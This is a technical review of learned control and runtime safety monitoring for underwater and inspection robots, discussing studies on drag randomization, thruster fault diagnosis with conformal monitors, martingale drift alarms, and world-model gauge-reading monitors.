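Assuming that drag is proportional to speed causes a similar problem. If the true drag is quadratic and a linear model matches it at 0.3 metres per second, the model gives only a third of the true drag at 0.9 metres per second.

Some forces are missing from the model completely. For example, a camera housing on one side of a vehicle may turn it as it moves forward. A model that treats each axis separately sets this turning moment to zero, so multiplying it by a random factor can't introduce it.

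Roche and colleagues think that the interactions between axes explain most of the fluid-based model's advantage, but they did not test this separately, for example by removing the interactions from that model and retraining it. They also never randomized the drag, so their experiment doesn't show that training on a wide range of drag coefficients would have failed.

Sheltraw, Lazouski and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that with a small surface boat in *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*. They replayed the thruster commands from four recorded manoeuvres in a simulator and adjusted nine values until the simulated boat moved like the real one. A policy trained with 10% randomization around those values held its position in a river with an error of 0.388 metres. With randomization of up to 30%, the error was 0.643 metres.

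Rewards in simulation were misleading here too. Another policy, trained after fitting all nine values to a single zigzag manoeuvre, earned about as much reward in training as the others. On the river it missed a turn, and its average path error was 2.909 metres, compared with 0.417 metres for the policy based on four manoeuvres. Each policy was tested in only three or four runs, in calm weather.

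### Heavy payloads in the docking study

The CORL-AUV result seems to conflict with an earlier study in which a much heavier payload caused little trouble. In *Learning to Dock*, Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues (2025) trained policies to steer a simulated BlueROV2 Heavy, a small ROV with eight thrusters, into an open box 0.7 metres wide. They tested each policy with no payload, with 3.5 kg mounted 15 cm forward, and with 7 kg mounted 30 cm forward.

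A policy trained without a payload or randomization docked about as accurately as the others in the first two tests. With a 7 kg payload, policies trained on random payloads of up to 5 kg got slightly closer to the dock. Training on a narrower range of payloads gave the worst orientation error in every test, and the wider range also gave slightly more error than no randomization. Randomization marginally improved orientation only when the policy received its last three observations instead of just the latest. Chang and colleagues suggest that a payload doesn't greatly change which command is best in a given position.

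The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. The docking study ran entirely in simulation and used the same box model of drag for training and testing, so the payload was the only unfamiliar condition. On Roche and colleagues' real vehicle, the policies had to cope with both the payload and errors in the drag model. The docking study is decent evidence that a payload alone needn't make a policy fail, but it can't show how the same policy would perform in real water.

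### AquaOrbit

Wide randomization of drag has worked on a real vehicle. In *AquaOrbit*, Yao, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to circle a printed marker while keeping it in view, as an inspection vehicle might circle a pier leg. For each training episode, they multiplied added mass, linear drag and quadratic drag by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and moved the centre of buoyancy by up to half a centimetre. The starting values came from a public simulation of a BlueROV2, although the real robot was a different vehicle weighing about 16 kg.

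The policy first completed 20 of 20 trials in a second simulator, where the team set the water forces to the most difficult end of the training range. It then went into an indoor pond measuring 5 by 3 metres, without further training:

| Task | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Ellipse | 7 of 8 |
| Figure of eight | 9 of 11 |
| Circle with changing depth, camera sometimes blocked | 5 of 6 |
| Circle with changing depth, moving marker | 8 of 10 |

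In total, 29 of the 35 trials succeeded. The failures on the first two tasks happened at the lowest point of the path, near the pond floor. In the last task, the marker once approached too quickly and once fell off its mount. The team doesn't attribute any failure to drag.

It is unclear how much the randomized water forces contributed, because Yao and colleagues did not retrain the policy without the random factors for drag and added mass. They did retrain it without several other features, including the simulated camera delay and the random starting positions. The pond had no current, and no independent system recorded the robot's position. Neither this robot nor the vehicle in Lameshur Bay was inspecting an industrial structure.

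### Currents and waves near a structure

Real inspections are often harder than any of these trials because the structure disturbs the water. A current flowing past a pier leg leaves a turbulent wake, and a vehicle has to enter that wake to photograph the downstream side. *Improving underwater vehicle manoeuvring and control*, from the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, states that AUVs can't yet work safely close to many structures because of turbulence and waves.

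Researchers at MARIN have trained a policy for this situation, though only in a two-dimensional fluid simulation. Lidtke, Rijpkema and Düz (2024) report in *General reinforcement learning control for AUV manoeuvring in turbulent flows* that it could also steer and carry out an inspection in the wake of a large cylinder, a flow it was not trained on. Extra sensors may help. In *Combining deep reinforcement learning and computational fluid dynamics for efficient navigation* (Lidtke, Rijpkema and Düz, 2023), a policy that also received force estimates from simulated pressure sensors on the hull performed significantly better than one with only position and velocity.

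A controller can also learn from one lap how to correct the next. De Kruif and Lidtke (2026), in *Autonomous monopile inspection in a turbulent wake*, simulated this with an AUV circling a monopile, the thick steel tube that supports many offshore wind turbines, in a current of 0.5 metres per second. The error in the camera's distance fell from 46 cm to 1 cm, and the largest heading error fell from 21 degrees to 1 degree. The controller corrects for the part of the wake that repeats from lap to lap, and random turbulence causes the remaining error. The simulation left out realistic sensors and thrusters, so the distance error at sea would probably be larger than 1 cm.

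Physical tests have covered parts of the problem. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance*, Chaffre, Wheare and colleagues (2023) used two extra thrusters to create a current in a pool with no structure in the way. A learned component adjusted the settings of a conventional controller, and the real vehicle performed about three times better than with fixed settings.

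*Aquaculture field robotics* (2024) describes trials in which an ROV inspected nets in the wave zone of real fish pens. Standard PID speed control was not good enough to follow the planned path safely. The team switched to controllers that estimate the strength and direction of the disturbance, but these use equations of motion rather than a trained network.

### Detecting unfamiliar forces during a dive

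A vehicle can detect an unfamiliar force by comparing its actual motion with the motion a model predicts. The difference is called a residual. Suppose a vehicle has a mass of 40 kg, including added mass, and its thrusters push with 20 N. If the model gives a drag of 12 N, the vehicle should accelerate at (20 − 12)/40 = 0.2 m/s². If it accelerates at only 0.05 m/s², the residual, expressed as a force, is 40 × (0.05 − 0.2) = −6 N. This means a 6 N force missing from the model is holding the vehicle back.

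Whether 6 N should trigger an alarm depends on how large the model's errors usually are. *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a way to learn this from normal dives. The software first estimates the unexplained force from the last 0.6 seconds of motion. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, then predicts how much unexplained force is normal for that motion. The residual is the estimated force minus the predicted force, and an alarm requires evidence collected over a 3-second window.

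In a tank, the monitor detected a sudden loss of thrust in about 2 seconds. Without the learned prediction, it raised false alarms before the loss. These were about as strong as the real alarm, so a higher threshold would not have solved the problem.

With this design, the monitor could be least sensitive when the vehicle moves in a way that it never did in training. A Gaussian process's predictions become less certain far from its training data, and the monitor then requires a larger residual before it raises an alarm. A second alarm for high uncertainty would cover this case.

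Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos also assume that there is no outside disturbance, so a current could look like a fault. A few simple movements can help to separate the causes:

| Cause | Holding still | Moving faster | Travelling back the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded weight | steady downward force | same force | same force |
| Current | push in one compass direction | stronger push | same compass direction |
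| Wrong drag model, in still water | no residual | larger residual | residual reverses |

A weak thruster would give a residual that follows the commands to that thruster.

*General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (2023) describes a similar check for gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy. The software raises an alarm when the glider's estimated speed is outside the normal range. It then compares its estimate of the water current with the glider's own estimate. If the two differ too much, it treats the alarm as probably false.

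Currents also change slowly during a dive. The monitor in *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (2025) compares the vehicle with a running simulation of it and updates the normal residual as

μₜ = (1 − α) · μₜ₋₁ + α · rₜ,

where rₜ is the latest residual and α sets the speed of the update. With α = 0.01, a new and constant force of 6 N would shrink to an apparent 2.2 N after 100 updates. This is useful if the force is a harmless current, but it would hide a rope that has caught on the vehicle. The monitor therefore updates only while an operator confirms that the vehicle is working normally.

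The controller can also use recent motion. *AquaWAM* (2026) estimates the current and each thruster's efficiency from the last 1.6 seconds, then corrects its prediction of the next half second.

None of these methods reacts instantly. At 0.5 metres per second, a vehicle travels a metre in the 2 seconds that the tank monitor needed, which is too far if the structure is half a metre away. It would be safer to test the controller in open water before approaching, by having the vehicle hold still and then swim a short distance out and back, and to repeat this after any change of payload. This would not test the controller in the wake close to the structure, so the first pass should be slow and at a greater distance.

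## A damaged thruster and a monitor for the fault detector

A vehicle can pass a handling test in open water and lose a thruster minutes later when seaweed or a fishing net jams the blades. The controller then sends commands that the vehicle can't carry out. A learned component can diagnose the fault from how the thrusters behave, but acting on a wrong diagnosis could shut off healthy thrusters.

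Researchers at Vanderbilt University studied this problem for Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated BlueROV2 with a learned fault detector and a runtime monitor that checks each diagnosis before the vehicle acts on it.

### From diagnosis to action

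This BlueROV2 has six thrusters, two vertical ones that control depth and roll and four horizontal ones set at 45 degrees. The fault detector is a small neural network that receives 13 numbers: the command to each thruster, each thruster's rotation speed, and the commanded change of heading. It chooses one of 22 classes. One class means the vehicle is healthy, or "nominal", and one covers both vertical thrusters. Each horizontal thruster has five classes, one for efficiency below 50% and four for steps of ten percentage points between 50% and 90%.

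The software then works through these steps:

1. The monitor scores the diagnosis. If the score is too low, the software ignores the diagnosis and treats the vehicle as nominal.
2. If the monitor accepts a diagnosis of "nominal", which covers any efficiency of 90% or more, nothing changes.
3. If a vertical thruster is weak, the software only raises a warning. Weakening the other one to match might leave the vehicle without enough thrust to surface. If the warnings persist, the vehicle surfaces.
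4. If a horizontal thruster has an efficiency between 50% and 90%, the software raises a mild warning and weakens its partner on the other side, because an uneven pair would turn the vehicle. For the 60–70% class it sets the partner to 65%, so a correct diagnosis leaves a mismatch of at most 5 points.
5. If a horizontal thruster is below 50%, the software raises a severe warning and switches off both thrusters in the pair. The vehicle keeps half of its horizontal thrust.

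### How the monitor scores a diagnosis

A second network converts the 13 numbers into a point v. Its training places examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart. If μ_y is the average position of the training examples in class y, the nonconformity score measures how badly an input x fits that class:

α(x, y) = ‖v − μ_y‖ / minⱼ ‖v − μⱼ‖, with j running over all the other classes.

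A point 1 unit from the centre of its own class and 4 units from the nearest other centre scores 0.25. A point far from every centre is about equally far from all of them, so its score is close to 1.

The p-value is the share of calibration scores that are at least as large:

p(x, y) = (number of calibration scores ≥ α(x, y)) / (number of calibration scores).

If 300 of 1,000 calibration scores are 0.25 or more, a score of 0.25 has a p-value of 0.30. If only 10 are 0.9 or more, a score of 0.9 has a p-value of 0.01, because few calibration examples fitted their class so badly. Raising an alarm whenever a p-value falls below a fixed limit would be essentially the same as applying the conformal threshold described at the start of this reference.

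The thruster monitor uses two quantities. Credibility is the p-value of the class that the detector chose, and confidence is 1 minus the largest p-value among the other 21 classes. Stojcsics and colleagues searched for the best way to combine them on eight test missions and arrived at

k = 0.9 · credibility − 0.3 · confidence,

with the monitor accepting a diagnosis if k is above −0.1. The minus sign is surprising. If the input fits no class, credibility might be 0.01 and confidence 0.99, which gives k = −0.288 and a rejection. But if another class fits well, with a p-value of 0.8, confidence is 0.20 and k is −0.051, so the monitor accepts a diagnosis even though a different one fits much better. The rule mostly catches inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. It did best on those eight missions, which is a small basis for a safety rule.

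The way the group chose its calibration data could also make the monitor reject too many diagnoses on new runs. The data come from 349 simulated runs with one sample per second, and the group shuffled all the samples before setting aside 20% for calibration. Neighbouring seconds of the same run could therefore fall on both sides of the split, and calibration examples would then fit their classes better than examples from a new run.

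### Results of 60 simulated missions

The group tested three missions for each of the 20 horizontal fault classes. Each mission had five waypoints and a limit of 150 seconds. The turns were sharper than in training, and the detector's accuracy fell from about 93% to 84%.

Stojcsics and colleagues report a recall of 84.05% without the monitor and 98.37% with it, but these two figures apparently measure different things. The first is the share of all diagnoses that were correct. The published numbers add up if the second is the share of correct diagnoses that the monitor accepted. On that reading, the results are:

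| Filter | Diagnoses rejected | Correct diagnoses accepted | Accepted diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Detector's own softmax probability, at least 0.99 | 81% | 21% | 96% |
| Credibility and confidence | 13% | 98% | 95% |

The monitor cut the error rate among accepted diagnoses from 16% to about 5% and caught about 70% of the wrong diagnoses. This is a good result, though the rise in recall to 98% makes it look more dramatic than it is. The softmax filter was slightly more accurate but discarded most of the correct diagnoses.

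The vehicle failed to finish 27 of the 60 missions without the system and 6 with it. (One sentence in the paper attributes these six failures to missions without the system, but the results for each fault class show otherwise.) All six involved a rear thruster at 41% efficiency. The detector had identified the correct fault class within about two seconds, so the failures came from the response, which shut off both rear thrusters.

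The average distance from the planned path fell from 5.75 metres to 1.99. The paper gives 1.63 metres instead of 1.99, but that average leaves out the two fault classes in which every mission failed. The software changed the thrust an average of 2.4 seconds after the fault. It took 8.4 seconds in the slowest class, a rear thruster at 86.5%.

All of this took place in a simulator, and every fault belonged to a class the detector had learned. The missions did not include two damaged thrusters at once or a thruster stuck at full power.

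### The default after a rejected diagnosis

When the monitor rejects a diagnosis, the software returns "nominal state" and leaves the controls unchanged. This is sensible for a single rejection, because the monitor rejects about one diagnosis in eight and the next one, a second later, may be acceptable. Waiting a second does little harm compared with switching off two healthy thrusters in the middle of a turn.

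Taking no action is the wrong default when the rejections continue. If a net catches two thrusters, for example, none of the 22 classes describes the fault, so the detector names a wrong class and the monitor correctly rejects it. The software records that the diagnosis was not trustworthy, but the vehicle carries on at full speed as if it were healthy. The 27 failed missions show how much damage inaction can do. The vehicle could still finish without any correction when a front-right thruster was at 41%, but all three missions failed when one of the rear thrusters was at 76.5%, which the software counts as a mild loss.

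A safer design would have a third state, "fault unknown", which it would enter after several rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, five in a row would happen by chance about 0.003% of the time. But they probably cluster in sharp turns, so engineers would have to use recorded dives to set how many rejections trigger the state. In that state, the vehicle could slow down or surface if it were away from any structure, but under a ship's hull it would first have to move clear.

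The same vehicle already responds in stages to unfamiliar sonar images. If the monitor for the pipe-tracking network detects that the images are increasingly unfamiliar, the vehicle first slows to its lowest forward speed. If they become more unfamiliar still, it stops using them to estimate the pipe's position. It returns to full speed once the images look normal again. Stojcsics and colleagues did not extend this approach to the thrusters.

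### Adding up evidence with a martingale

A graded response needs a measure that stays low after one odd input and rises after many. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, another Vanderbilt study, use a martingale, which describes a gambler's capital in a fair game. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes a tester who starts with a capital of 1 and bets repeatedly against the assumption that the new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. If the assumption is true, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the tester has no expected profit, so a large capital is evidence of a shift.

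Betting on small p-values changes the capital M at each step to

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · ε · pₜ^(ε − 1),

where ε is between 0 and 1. The bet is fair because the average of ε · p^(ε − 1) over all p from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. With ε = 0.5 the factor is 0.5/√p, so the capital grows whenever p is below 0.25. Suppose that a vehicle swims into a cloud of silt after its second image:

| Image | p-value | Factor | Capital |
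|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 5.21 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 130 |

In a fair game, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/a is at most a. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of sounding falsely during a dive, however long the dive lasts. Here it sounds at the fifth image. An alarm at any p-value below 0.05 would have sounded two images earlier, but it would also sound falsely on one ordinary image in 20.

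This guarantee can delay alarms, because the capital tends to shrink while everything is normal. With ε = 0.5 it typically falls by about 18% per image and reaches around four billionths after 100 ordinary images. An alarm would then take 14 images with p = 0.01, compared with two from a capital of 1. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore calculate the martingale afresh over a short window of recent inputs, or add up its values in a running total that can't fall below zero. They also average over all values of ε, so nobody has to choose one.

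Video causes another problem, because the martingale counts an unusual but harmless weld 30 times if it stays in view for 30 frames. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, warns that the capital then keeps growing even on familiar inputs. One remedy is a network that generates several variations of the current image, each with its own p-value, so that the evidence comes from a single moment. The other is the short window, although its p-values are still not independent and the 5% limit no longer strictly holds. In a simulated car that had to brake in heavy rain, these methods detected the unfamiliar images in less than a second with very few false alarms. Koutsoukos also lists pipeline inspection by an AUV among the test cases, but gives no error rates for it.

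A bet on small p-values can also miss a fault completely. If a camera freezes on an ordinary picture with a p-value of 0.60, the capital shrinks by 35% with every frame and the alarm never sounds. *WATCH* (2025) uses a different bet, which multiplies the capital by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). With ε = 1, the capital would grow by 10% per frame and reach an alarm threshold of 20 after 32 frames. Engineers don't know in advance which bet will work. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) spreads the stake over a family of bets while keeping the limit on false alarms, but notes that this alone does not guarantee faster detection.

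### Monitoring the assumptions behind a safety proof

A martingale measures how unusual the inputs have become, which is a poor guide to the danger to the vehicle. A group at the University of Pennsylvania, also funded by Assured Autonomy, addressed safety directly, using the example of an AUV that follows a pipeline with a neural-network controller. Verification software can prove that a model of the AUV will stay within a safe distance of the pipe, but the proof holds only under certain assumptions about the real vehicle and its surroundings. The group proposed monitoring those assumptions during the dive.

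Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues list six assumptions in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. The vehicle must be in a state that the proof covers, it must respond to commands as the model predicts, and its estimates of the pipe's distance and direction must be accurate to within a stated error. The measured distance to an obstacle must also be accurate, and the detector must not miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there.

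Only some of these assumptions matter at any moment. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, a false detection is impossible, but a missed one would be dangerous. If it has detected an obstacle, the obstacle has to be real and the distance has to be right. Leaving out the irrelevant assumptions prevents needless alarms. (The formula printed in the paper swaps missed and false detections, which contradicts the paper's explanation.)

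Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tested a version with two assumptions. The first monitor estimates the probability M₁ that the vehicle's position and heading are within the region covered by the proof. The second estimates the probability M₂ that its recent movements match the model. The simplest rule of combination is their product,

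C = M₁ · M₂.

If the monitors give 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is their product, 0.72. This is exact if the two assumptions fail independently and both monitors are well calibrated. If the failures are dependent, the true probability can be higher or lower than the product. For example, if each monitor gives 0.8, the product is 0.64, but the true probability that both assumptions hold is 0.8 if they always fail together and 0.6 if they never do.

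In each of 194 simulated runs, the vehicle headed towards the pipe and had to turn sharply to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. A steering fin had a 33% chance of sticking, which violates the second assumption. The group measured how well each confidence value predicted whether the vehicle would remain safe for the next 30 seconds. AUROC here compares safe moments with unsafe ones, and the calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual share of safe outcomes:

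| Source of the confidence value | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Position and heading only | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Match with the model only | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.807 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian rule | 0.917 | 0.140 |

The product is only slightly better than the first monitor alone, but it lets separate teams build and calibrate the monitors without collecting joint data. The Bayesian rule needs recordings of both monitors together, but it updates the confidence estimate at every step, so it can accumulate evidence over time.

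An operator who fears missed alarms more than false ones can calibrate the monitors more cautiously. The product was then, on average, below the actual rate of safe outcomes at every confidence level. But the calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.310, so the vehicle would often have been safer than the monitor indicated.

When either assumption failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, which is why monitoring the assumptions predicted danger so well here. The link between failed assumptions and danger was probably this strong largely because the vehicle had to make a tight turn. On a straight stretch with 20 metres to spare, the same stuck fin might do no harm for minutes. Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge that a violated assumption need not endanger the mission, and they leave open how a vehicle should respond when its confidence drops.

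### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe ones

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), who include two of the same Pennsylvania researchers, turn this concession into a general objection to novelty detection. They argue that an unfamiliar input need not be unsafe, because the network may handle it or the vehicle may tolerate the network's error.

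Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with a cartpole, a standard simulated task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The system counts as safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. They trained a small network under one set of conditions, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, running 100 simulations for each setting. Under many settings, the movements became very unlikely relative to the training data, but the safety margin stayed high. Changing the mass hardly mattered on average, while stronger gravity and certain pole lengths caused failures. A novelty monitor would have raised alarms both when the system failed and when it stayed safe under unfamiliar conditions.

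Familiar inputs can be unsafe too. In the group's driving tests, simulated cars also came too close to obstacles under their training conditions, which a novelty monitor is not designed to flag.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, make a similar case for classifiers. They criticise conformal martingales for reacting to any change, harmful or not, and propose raising an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. This method suits a corrosion detector well, but it needs correct labels for some of the new images, so an inspector would have to keep checking a sample.

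Lin and colleagues monitor a moving vehicle's safety margin directly. A network predicts a car's next five states from its last five. The predicted margin is the smallest distance to any obstacle over those five steps, minus the required distance. The monitor raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.

Adaptive conformal prediction sets the allowance. Ordinary conformal prediction would fix it in advance from calibration data. The adaptive version corrects the error level aₜ after each step:

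aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g · (a − eₜ),

where a is the target error rate, g is the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the prediction overstated the margin by more than the allowance and 0 otherwise. With the group's values, a = 0.1 and g = 0.005, each such error lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the allowance larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one prediction in ten is wrong, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The monitor also retrains its prediction network on the cases it predicted badly, since otherwise the allowance could become so large that alarms would be constant.

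The first test used a small simulated racing car that steers down a corridor by lidar, with five of its 21 laser beams missing. In the second, a car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track met up to five. Recall and precision here refer to predicted violations of the required distance:

| Test and method | Recall | Precision | Warning time (steps, at most 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing beams, prediction only | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
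| Missing beams, adaptive allowance | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| Missing beams, allowance and retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| More cars, prediction only | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.16 |
| More cars, adaptive allowance | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.88 |
| More cars, allowance and retraining | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.93 |

The full method predicted nearly all violations, almost as early as possible. With more cars on the track, about four in ten alarms were false. In the corridor, most of the improvement came from retraining, which needs examples of the new condition. A vehicle doesn't have those examples when it first encounters the condition.

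The guarantee also covers only the average over a long run. For a run of 200 steps, the formula guarantees only about 80% correct allowances instead of 90%. The errors can also occur close together on the hardest parts of the course, such as sharp corners, where Lin and colleagues found sudden drops in safety.

The method needs a safety rule that engineers can write down and that doesn't change during the run. It also assumes that the monitor's map, vehicle state and obstacle positions are all free of error. That assumption fails for an underwater vehicle beside a pier. If its sonar places the wall a metre too far away, the predicted margin and the measured margin, which the monitor later uses to correct itself, are both a metre too large. Because the two agree, the allowance stays small and the vehicle gets no warning. Catching this error would take a separate check on the sonar, such as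 a comparison with the camera.

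## Gauge reading by a legged robot: known failures and new ones

A robot that reads a pressure gauge can usually stand still and try again after a bad picture, so a false alarm does little harm beyond the delay. But trying again only helps if the robot changes the right thing. Zooming in may sharpen a distant dial, but it won't help if a pipe hides the needle.

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, describe a runtime monitor that distinguishes failures it has learned from new ones. The group works at Stanford University and the Californian robotics company Field AI. It sorts videos of gauges into three classes:

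- In a success, the camera centres the gauge and the robot can read it accurately.
- In a known failure, the robot gives a wrong reading because something hides part of the gauge, the angle is too wide or the gauge is out of the picture.
- In an OOD case, shadow, glare or blur prevents any reading.

The group considers known failures more dangerous, because a wrong number could hide abnormal pressure, while a missing number is at least visibly missing.

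### Two models and a decision rule

The monitor uses world models, which are networks that predict what a robot's sensors will record next. Software from the chipmaker NVIDIA, called the Cosmos Tokenizer, first compresses each video frame into a grid of numbers z, the frame's latent representation. The world model receives zₜ and predicts the next one, ẑₜ₊₁. The latent prediction error is the difference between this prediction and the real next frame, and a video's score is its largest error:

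ℓ = maxₜ ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

Ho and colleagues trained one world model on successful videos and another on failed ones. Each model should predict its own kind of video well and other kinds badly. Each has a conformal threshold set from held-out videos of that kind, and it "accepts" a video if the score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose that both thresholds are 1. Four videos might then score as follows:

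| Video | Success model | Failure model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, centred dial | 0.6 (accepts) | 2.0 (rejects) | success |
| Pipe in front of the needle | 1.8 (rejects) | 0.7 (accepts) | known failure |
| Sun reflected in the glass | 2.3 (rejects) | 1.9 (rejects) | OOD |
| Dial near the edge of the picture | 0.9 (accepts) | 0.8 (accepts) | none |

The rule has no label for the last row. A robot should probably treat such a video as unconfirmed and take another look, since one of the models classifies it as a failure.

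### The videos

The videos last about 10 seconds each and come from an office and an industrial site. The robot stood still while a person steered its camera, which can pan, tilt and zoom.

| Use | Successes | Known failures | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Validation | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Calibration | 45 | 37 | 0 |
| Testing | 45 | 37 | 53 |

These add up to 257 videos. The paper gives a total of 290 and doesn't explain the other 33.

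Fourteen videos are very few for training a video model. Training on so few was possible because the Cosmos Tokenizer, which the group left unchanged, had already learned to compress video from a much larger collection. Training each world model still took about 34 hours.

### Why a higher threshold made everything worse

Ho and colleagues tested three thresholds, at the 90th, 95th and 100th percentiles of the calibration scores. The published percentages for latent prediction error correspond to these numbers of correctly labelled videos:

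| Threshold | OOD | Known failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 of 53 (91%) | 34 of 37 (92%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| 95% | 41 of 53 (77%) | 33 of 37 (89%) | 34 of 45 (76%) |
| 100% | 0 of 53 | 0 of 37 | 4 of 45 (9%) |

One would expect a higher threshold to miss more OOD cases but label more successes correctly, and the paper's text describes this trade-off. The numbers show otherwise, because the label "success" has two conditions:

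ℓₛ ≤ ηₛ and ℓ_f > η_f,

where ℓₛ and ℓ_f are the scores from the success and failure models, and ηₛ and η_f are their thresholds. Raising ηₛ makes the first condition easier to meet, but raising η_f makes the second harder. At the 100% setting, η_f is the highest score of any failed calibration video. The failed videos vary a lot, from blocked dials to missing ones, so this threshold is high enough for the failure model to accept most clear views too. Both models then accept the video and it gets no label.

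Conformal prediction doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how often each model rejects videos of its own kind.

The drop to zero for OOD cases also shows how much a single calibration video can matter. At the 100% setting, the threshold depends on the most extreme of 45 calibration videos, which makes it fragile. The success model rejected none of the 53 OOD videos at this setting, so at least one successful calibration video must have scored as high as the worst of them.

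At the 90% setting, the errors on OOD videos were fairly harmless. The success model rejected 50 of the 53 videos, including all 48 that the failure model rejected. So two videos would count as known failures, three would get no label, and none would count as a success. At the 100% setting, four OOD videos would count as successes.

Labelling a known failure as a success would be the worst mistake, because a wrong reading would then go into the records as a good one. The monitor mislabelled three known failures at the 90% setting, but the paper doesn't report which labels they received.

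The 91% comes from 48 of 53 videos, which is compatible with a true rate between about 80% and 96%. The group also chose the best combination of score and threshold, from seven scores and three thresholds, after seeing the results on the test videos. This tends to favour combinations that did well by chance.

On a real route, unlike in the test set, most readings would succeed. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 readings, of which 950 have a clear view, 30 are known failures and 20 are OOD. At the measured rates, the monitor would fail to confirm about 84 of the clear views and would correctly label about 28 known failures and 18 OOD cases. Nearly two thirds of the second looks would be unnecessary, which is acceptable if a second look takes a few seconds.

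### Earlier than a human observer

The monitor usually reached its threshold before a person watching the video noticed the outcome. At the 95% setting, the average lead for latent prediction error was 1.8 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the class and model.

Assigning the label at the first threshold crossing, as the printed rule does, could be risky. On OOD videos, the failure model's score crossed its threshold on average 2.5 seconds before the human observer noticed, and the success model's score 1.8 seconds before, though the two averages cover slightly different videos. Between the two crossings, only the success model still accepts the video, so the rule would label it a success. A robot can avoid this error by waiting until the end of the video to record a success, while still reacting immediately when the success model rejects.

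### Reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance

The choice of score mattered as much as the threshold. These are the shares of videos labelled correctly at the 90% setting:

| Score | OOD | Known failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction error | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Training loss | 85% | 89% | 80% |
| Straight-line distance from the average | 55% | 81% | 40% |
| Reconstruction error | 49% | 49% | 40% |
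| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Reconstruction error measures how much a frame's pixels change when the tokenizer compresses and decompresses it. It did badly because NVIDIA trained the tokenizer to reproduce all kinds of video. The tokenizer can reproduce a dial covered in glare about as well as a clear one, so the error is a poor indicator of whether the dial is readable. Prediction error probably worked better because the world models had learned from only 14 videos each and were poor at predicting anything else. If so, a world model with much broader training might predict glare well too, which would make prediction error less useful.

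Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point z lies from the average μ of the calibration data, relative to how much those data vary in that direction:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With one feature, D is simply the number of standard deviations from the average. With two features that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the formula becomes

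D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19,

where x and y are the distances from the average. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the average in a straight line. But D² is 1.05 for the first and 20 for the second, because the two features normally rise and fall together.

This sensitivity becomes a problem when there are many features and few videos. The compressed frame is a grid of 32 by 18 positions, so even one number per position gives 576 features, and their covariance matrix has about 166,000 separate entries. Forty-five videos are too few to determine that many values. In some directions the calibration videos will hardly vary, just by chance, and the formula divides by that tiny variance. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the calibration set and a good new video differs from the calibration mean by 0.1, this feature alone adds 100 to D².

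Ho and colleagues therefore suspect that the 100% score for OOD cases comes from overfitting, and that the monitor would also reject valid readings that merely look different. When they made the covariance estimate more stable, successes and OOD cases became hard to tell apart. The timing of the rejections also supports their suspicion. With Mahalanobis distance, the failure model rejected successful videos an average of 9 seconds before the human observer reached a conclusion, which in a 10-second video is almost at the start.

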